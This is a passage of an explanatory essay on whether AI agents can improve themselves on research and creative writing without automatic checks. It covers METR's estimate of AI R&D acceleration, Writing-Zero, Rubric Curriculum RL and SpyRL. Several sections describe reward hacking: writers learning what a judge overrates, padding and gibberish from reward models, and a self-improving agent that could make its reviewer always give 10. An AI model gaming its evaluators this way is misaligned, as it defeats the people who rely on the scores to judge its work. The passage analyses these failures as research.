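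The agents' main failures were errors of judgement. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The agents also abandoned promising ideas after small, weak experiments. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents mostly added caveats and kept the same approach.

Those AI reviews raised many of the same objections as the human experts, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. But as Kirgis and colleagues point out, both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have had the same record. The results are therefore weak evidence that models can judge research better than they can do it. Testing whether an automatic reviewer can recognise good research would require giving it good papers to review.

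Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI system had written them. The sample was small partly because each paper took an expert days to review. The time reviewers need also limits human scoring of stories.

Designing a benchmark is another research task that is only partly checkable. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, had an agent create benchmarks meant to be difficult for AI systems. Claude Opus 5 scored 98.0 out of 100 on one that the agent built alone, and 65.9 on another for which a person had supplied detailed instructions and source material. The comparison is rough, because the benchmarks covered different subjects and had only ten tasks each. Impossible tasks also produce low scores, so the researchers required a working reference solution, which a program could check, and used a model to judge whether the tasks were valid and useful.

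The best current evidence about AI's effect on research inside a company has the same limitation. After an 11-week investigation, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR thought the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included.

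Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Infobae, METR also warned that its index covers easily verified tasks and may exaggerate the real improvement. The index could also turn out to be too low if AI takes over more of the research.

Salvaggio compares METR's figures with the rejected papers and argues that progress on verifiable tasks does not necessarily bring the other abilities that self-improvement requires. The two findings are compatible because AI at Anthropic mainly assists human researchers, who can make the judgements that the agents in the NeurIPS experiment made badly. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), says METR concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to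 model training on its own.

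## Substitutes for an automatic check

Creative work lacks an automatic check, so researchers have tried substitutes such as trained judges, lists of criteria and games with a definite outcome. Most of these experiments train a model's weights rather than letting an agent edit its own code. They show how reliable an evaluator stays when a system optimises for its verdicts, but they do not test a complete self-improvement loop.

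The training method is reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several responses to a request, an evaluator gives each one a numerical reward, and training adjusts the weights to make highly rewarded responses more likely. A search over agent code could use the same evaluators to compare versions of an agent. Training changes the weights in many small steps, but a single edit to an agent's code can exploit an evaluator immediately. For example, an agent could start writing fifty drafts of every poem and submit the one that a copy of the evaluator scores highest.

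### Comparing responses in pairs

The usual judge in this kind of training is a reward model, which reads one response and returns one score. Writers trained this way tend to produce longer responses and to add passages explaining how well they have met the request. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Writing-Zero*, replaced the single score with a comparison between two responses. They prepared the judge in three steps:

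1. They selected about 10,000 pairs of written responses, each with a recorded preference for one of the two.
2. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged 1,000 of these pairs in both orders. The researchers kept the 500 pairs that it judged correctly both times and trained their own model to imitate its reasoning.
3. They trained this model further with reinforcement learning. It earned a reward of 1 for giving the preferred response the higher score, or less if the two scores were within two points of each other, and a penalty of 1 for getting the order wrong.

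The finished judge writes down principles that suit the request, criticises both responses and gives each a score from 0 to 10. Another model then learns to write, with the judge fixed:

1. The writer produces a group of responses to one request, for example 16.
2. The program picks one of them at random as a reference.
3. The judge compares every response with the reference. A response earns 1 if it wins and −1 otherwise.
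4. The program discards the group if the results are too one-sided. With 16 responses, a split of 13 to 3 is enough.

The reference comes from the current group because a response saved from an earlier round would soon be too easy to beat.

Jia and colleagues applied this method to a pretrained model with no instruction training and called the result Writing-Zero. For comparison, they also trained the same pretrained model with an ordinary reward model. They scored all three models on 211 user requests, using a separate scoring model based on human annotations. The original model scored 1.23, the version trained with the ordinary reward model 2.83, and Writing-Zero 3.84.

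On WritingBench, a public benchmark, the order was reversed. The version with the ordinary reward model scored 8.87 and Writing-Zero 8.29, even though the former wrote worse. Some of its responses had turned into unreadable gibberish early in training, and about 22% of its average response was unnecessary explanation, compared with less than 5% for Writing-Zero.

The pairwise judge agreed with the recorded preference on only 57.5% of pairs in a test set of creative and cultural writing and 54.8% in a set of everyday messages and posts. The ordinary reward model, which had far more training data, reached 64.7% and 62.8%. The less accurate judge still produced the better writer, perhaps because its mistakes were harder to exploit. However, Jia and colleagues changed both the judge and how training used its verdicts, so the experiment cannot show which change mattered. A majority vote over eight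 judgements raised the pairwise judge's accuracy by less than three points on either set, so most of its errors were consistent, and a writer could learn to exploit them.

### The generation-verification gap

A judge can help a writer improve if it recognises good work more reliably than the writer produces it. Motwani and colleagues call this difference the generation-verification gap. Let G be the average quality of a single response from a model, and V the average quality of the response that the model selects from several attempts. The gap is V − G. For two attempts, they prove that

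gap = μ × ν

where μ is the average difference in quality between two responses to the same request. The judge's skill, ν, is how far above one half its chance of choosing the better response lies, with large differences in quality counting for more than small ones.

Suppose a model writes a good story, worth 0.8, half the time and a weak one, worth 0.4, the other half. Its average is 0.6. Two of its stories differ in quality half the time, by 0.4 when they do, so μ is 0.2. If the judge picks the better story in 75% of those cases, ν is 0.25 and the gap is 0.05. Writing two stories and keeping the judge's choice therefore raises the average to 0.65.

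Reinforcement learning can make that gain permanent. In an idealised version of the training, a small step of size β that rewards the judge's preferences changes average quality by approximately

(β/2) × gap

Motwani and colleagues present this as an explanation of why their method can work and do not claim that it guarantees success in practice. The result also requires a positive gap for the stories that the model is writing at that moment, so a measurement at the start of training says little about step 1,000. The gap can disappear in three ways:

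- The responses become so similar in quality that there is nothing to choose between them, and μ falls to zero.
- The judge can no longer tell the better response from the worse one, and ν falls to zero.
- The writer discovers what the judge overrates, and ν becomes negative. If the judge in the example picked the better story only 40% of the time, the gap would be −0.02, and training on its choices would make the writing worse.

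The last case is over-optimisation, an instance of Goodhart's law in which the model judge's score keeps rising while the quality it is supposed to measure falls. Motwani and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton that described how real quality declines as a system optimises harder for a learned reward.

Models picked the best of their own stories, and GPT-5.2 was the final judge. The gap was larger for a model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) than for one with 4 billion.

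In an experiment in *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li and colleagues used one model, Muse Spark 1.1, both to build benchmarks and to review them. As a reviewer, it caught two mistakes it had made as a builder. Some supposedly neutral evidence files gave away the answers, and a file cited as a textbook chapter was really the home page of a school of public health. These are factual faults, though, and a dull story may be harder to recognise.

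### Changing the criteria during training

A rubric is a list of criteria for good work. In the standard approach, a judge reads a story, considers the whole rubric and returns one score. When Motwani and colleagues used this approach to train Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, the reward rose almost to its maximum. But its stories did not steadily improve in automated comparisons with the untrained model. They became more repetitive, and a few contained strings of stray symbols.

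The researchers also trained models on one criterion at a time, such as plot coherence. Performance on that criterion kept improving, but the overall quality of the stories peaked at around step 100 and then declined. Their method, Rubric Curriculum RL, therefore adds a new criterion every 100 steps:

1. The model writes eight stories for the same prompt.
2. A frozen copy of the original model compares every pair of stories on one criterion. A story's reward for that criterion is the share of the other seven that it beats.
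3. The judge repeats this for every criterion introduced so far.
4. The program combines the results. The newest criterion receives half the total weight, and the older ones share the other half equally.
5. After 100 steps, the program adds another criterion.

In the fifth stage, for example, the newest criterion has a weight of 1/2 and the four older ones have 1/8 each. The list has 13 criteria, starting with whether the story follows the prompt and ending with originality. Once all 13 are in use, each group of eight stories requires 28 × 13 = 364 comparisons, one for each pair of stories on each criterion.

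Judging each criterion separately shows more clearly what a story did well. In a simple statistical model, a single verdict that weighs 13 criteria equally gives about 1/169 (1/13²) as much information about any one of them as a comparison on that criterion alone. A story with better dialogue but a worse plot might win overall, and the win would then count in the plot's favor too.

Motwani and colleagues report that standard self-improvement methods stall or collapse within 50 to 250 steps, while theirs was still improving the model after 1,000. By step 1,300, stories by the model trained with their method won about 75% of comparisons with the untrained model's stories, averaged over five training runs. The standard rubric method levelled off between 55% and 65%. Entropy, a measure of variety in the model's choice of words, ended at 93% of its original value with the new method and 73% with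 the standard method.

The researchers tested the method's two main changes separately to find out which mattered. They used GPT-5.2 to judge the comparisons on FictionBench, a set of story prompts.

| Criteria | Reward | Wins against the untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Whole rubric throughout | One score per story | 57.5% |
| New criterion every 100 steps | One score per story | 55.7% |
| Whole rubric throughout | Comparisons between stories | 69.6% |
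| New criterion every 100 steps | Comparisons between stories | 73.9% |

Most of the improvement comes from comparing stories. The changing criteria added about four points, less than the standard error of a test with 40 pairs of stories. They made a clearer difference on another benchmark, where the full method was rated 1,577 and the version that compared stories using a fixed rubric was rated 1,195, with the untrained model set at 1,000. The planned order of the criteria, from basic to advanced skills, brought no advantage, since three random orders had win rates of 73.9%, 79.6% and 81.0% on FictionBench.

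The pattern was different for health questions, where changing the criteria while giving each answer a single score improved results by 13.4%, almost as much as the full method's 14.6%. The standard rubric method improved them by 8.3%. Motwani and colleagues suggest that single scores work better for health because the criteria are easier to verify. A judge can more reliably check whether an answer lists a treatment's side effects than rate a story's emotional effect.

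The method postpones over-optimisation but has not eliminated it. The last criterion was added at step 1,200 and training ended at step 1,300, so the experiment does not show what happens once the list runs out. People have to supply the list, and Motwani and colleagues leave finding new criteria automatically to future work. The improved model also remained weaker than larger ones. Its stories won 27.9% of comparisons with those of an untrained 14-billion-parameter model, up from 1.8% before training.

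### Turning writing into a game

Another approach replaces the question "Which story is best?" with one that has a definite answer. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *From RLVR to RLSVR*, based their method, SpyRL, on the party game *Who Is the Spy?* Five copies of a model play each round:

1. The program chooses a writing prompt and secretly makes one player the spy.
2. Four players, the civilians, receive the whole prompt. The spy receives a version with a continuous 20% of it hidden.
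3. All five write a story of 300 to 500 words.
4. Each player reads all the stories and votes for the likely spy, or abstains.
5. A voter earns a reward for identifying the spy. A writer does better by attracting few votes.

The program knows who the spy is, so it can check every vote without a judge. Let m be the number of votes for the spy, k the number for a particular civilian and c the average number per civilian. The writers' rewards are

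spy: −β(m − c)

civilian: (β/4)(m − c) − λ(k − c)

where β and λ are adjustable weights. Suppose both weights are 1, the spy receives three votes and two of the civilians receive one vote each. Then c is 0.5, the spy's reward is −2.5, and the civilians earn 0.125 if they received a vote and 1.125 if they did not. The five rewards always add up to zero. Before training on them, the program subtracts the average for each role, because the spy has a harder job.

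Training alternates between voting and writing. The model practises voting until it identifies the spy about 90% of the time, then practises writing until at least 40% of the votes are wrong.

The program can verify the spy's identity but not the quality of a story. The writers' rewards still depend on other models' opinions, expressed as votes. The voters' prompt also lists signs of poor writing, such as a shallow story, weak narrative craft and low creativity, so it brings people's ideas about good writing into the game, much as a rubric does. The advantage over an ordinary model judge is that voters are rewarded for identifying the spy correctly. A voter that always suspects the shortest story will lose rewards if the spy's stories are no shorter than the others.

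The game could also discourage originality. The instructions tell voters that players who saw the prompt tend to converge on the same theme, so a civilian who interprets it unusually may look like the spy. But in tests of the trained models, novelty was among the qualities that improved most.

Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o rank the five stories from each of 100 games, and stories with more votes tended to rank lower. On one set of prompts, GPT-4o preferred the trained model's stories to the untrained model's in 81% of comparisons, and Gemini 3.5 Flash gave almost the same result. SpyRL performed about as well as a model trained on GPT-4o's rubric scores, winning 48.9% of automated comparisons against it, without the roughly $900 that those scores cost.

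Several variations of SpyRL failed. The researchers tested them mainly on maths because correct answers are available. The table shows accuracy on 500 maths problems.

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 68.2% |
| Only the writing stage trained, with fixed voters | 72.3% |
| Writing and voting trained at the same time | 53.1% |
| Rewards not adjusted for each role | 61.9% |
| Full method | 79.5% |

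With fixed voters, progress almost stopped after 40 of the 100 rounds because the voters could not tell increasingly good answers apart. When both stages changed at once, weak voters gave the writers misleading rewards. The writers then produced poorer answers, which gave the voters worse material to practice on. A self-improving agent that edited its own judge could run into the same problem. It is unclear whether these results apply to stories.

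Skill at a checkable task did not carry over to creative writing. A model trained only on the maths version of the game wrote worse stories than the untrained model, winning 40.9% of comparisons against it. A model trained on the summary version won 59.1%.

### Experts and executable tests

In another part of *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li and colleagues use reinforcement learning to train a model to write better, scoring its texts with rubrics they have aligned with human experts. They want research agents to communicate more clearly, a narrower goal than writing good fiction. Because the rubrics contain the experts' standards, nobody has to read every text the model writes during training. But experts would still have to read the trained model's highest-scoring texts to check whether the rubrics remain accurate.

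A coding experiment in the same paper shows how much can be lost when a model judge replaces an automatic check. Li and colleagues trained a small model on conversations they generated between a simulated user and a coding assistant. Normally, the system ran the solutions against tests to decide which conversations were valid and suitably difficult. In one version, a model judge compared the solutions with the correct answer instead.

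The untrained model averaged 21.0 across three coding benchmarks. Training on conversations selected with tests raised the average to 34.0, while training on conversations selected by the model judge raised it only to 25.0, less than a third of the gain. Training on the judge's selections also lowered the score on one benchmark from 36.8 to 28.0. The judge had a correct answer for comparison, which would not be available for a task such as judging poems.

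### Judges that change with the agent

A search can use a model judge without training any weights. In 2023, Herbie Bradley and colleagues did this for creative writing in *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback*. Language models varied existing texts, rated their quality and sorted them by features such as genre, and an archive kept the highest-rated text of each kind. The search filled more of the categories with highly rated texts than methods that did not aim for variety. Keeping varied texts helps prevent the loss of diversity that can close the generation-verification gap, but it does not correct a judge that rewards the wrong qualities. The search also revised only the texts and left the program that wrote them unchanged.

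The Red Queen Gödel Machine, a self-improving system from 2026, evolves a reviewer alongside the coder. The reviewer could learn to recognise faults that earlier versions would miss, and the SpyRL results show why this is useful. But a changing reviewer also makes scores hard to interpret. Suppose an agent's first version gets 6 out of 10 from the first reviewer, and its tenth version gets 8 from the tenth reviewer. The agent may have improved, or the reviewer may have become more lenient. If the system keeps whatever raises the score, the easiest edit is to make the reviewer always give 10.

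Comparing outputs with each other does not solve this. In Rubric Curriculum RL, the average reward within a group of eight stories is always one half, because every win for one story is a loss for another. This prevents scores from inflating, but the average would still be one half if all eight stories became worse. A writer and a judge that change together could both come to favor something no reader likes, such as very long sentences, and their scores would not reveal it.

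The system therefore needs an outside standard, which is some source of evidence that neither the agent nor its judge can alter. Existing systems use different ones:

| System | What changes | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Writing-Zero | The writer | A judge trained on recorded preferences |
| Rubric Curriculum RL | The writer and the active criteria | A frozen judge and a list of 13 criteria |
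| SpyRL | The writers and the voters | The program's record of who the spy was |
| DGM-Hyperagents on paper review | The agent code | Stored conference decisions |
| Benchmark-building in *Aligning Autoresearch* | The benchmark | Rules for the review, and tests with AI models that the agent never hears about |

Each standard measures only part of what people want. Identifying the spy is different from recognising a good story, and a preference recorded for old texts may not apply to new ones. In coding, tests can settle many disputes between two reviewers, because a reviewer that approves code with an obvious bug is wrong regardless of its successor's verdict. For creative work, the corresponding evidence is readers' opinions.

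A system with an evolving judge could use human readers sparingly. It could keep a secret set of pairs of texts that people have already compared, and adopt a new judge only if it agrees with those people at least as often as the old one did. It could then rescore earlier versions of the agent so that all the scores come from the new judge. The secret set would slowly become outdated as the agent's writing changed, so people would have to compare new texts from time to time. At ten minutes a story, one reader would need about 33 hours to compare 100 new pairs, which is practical every few weeks but not after every edit.

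### What human readers judged

Three of the projects asked people to judge the trained models' writing. In each case the people read the work after training had ended.

| Comparison | Readers | Result for the first model |
|---|---|---|
| Writing-R1 against its starting model | People, 166 cases | 47 better, 106 the same, 13 worse |
| Writing-R1 against the same model trained with an ordinary reward model | People, 166 cases | 28 better, 120 the same, 18 worse |
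| Rubric Curriculum RL against the untrained model | Three professionals, 500 pairs each | Preferred 70.5% of the time |
| SpyRL against the untrained model | Ten PhD students, 200 story prompts | Preferred 80.0% of the time |
| SpyRL against Absolute Zero, another self-improvement method | Ten PhD students, 200 story prompts | Preferred 74.0% of the time |

Writing-R1, a sister model of Writing-Zero, started from a model already trained to follow instructions, and readers clearly preferred it to that starting model. The comparison with an ordinary reward model is less convincing, because 28 wins and 18 losses could easily be due to chance. Nobody reported a human evaluation of Writing-Zero itself, so the evidence for its larger advantage comes from the separate scoring model.

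The professionals who read the stories from Rubric Curriculum RL all chose the same story in 70.8% of cases, compared with 25% if each had chosen at random. Their verdicts are good evidence that the training improved the model's stories. But the professionals saw no stories from the standard rubric method, so the claim that changing criteria work better than fixed ones depends on model judges.

On a second set of 200 prompts, the PhD students again preferred SpyRL, choosing it over the untrained model 85.0% of the time and over Absolute Zero 72.0% of the time. Each prompt had only one reader, so these results don't measure agreement between readers. Absolute Zero was also a weak opponent for creative writing because it relies on answers that a program can verify. The comparison with GPT-4o's rubric scores would have been more demanding, but people did not judge it.

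These results weaken the argument that a loop cannot reliably improve creative work without an accurate automatic check. Models trained on imperfect verdicts produced stories that people preferred, in one case after 1,300 steps. But in the same experiments, an ordinary reward model led to gibberish and a fixed rubric led to repetition. How long a judge remains useful seems to depend on the kind of mistakes it makes and on whether the standard changes before the writing model learns to exploit them.

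None of these experiments shows that human readers prefer an agent's creative work after it has improved its own code. In the three studies, people compared models with different weights. A direct test would keep the model fixed and let an agent rewrite its prompts, tools and workflow with the help of a pairwise judge. Readers would then compare stories written by the first and last versions of the agent in response to new requests, without knowing which version wrote which story. Both versions would need the same budget for drafts.
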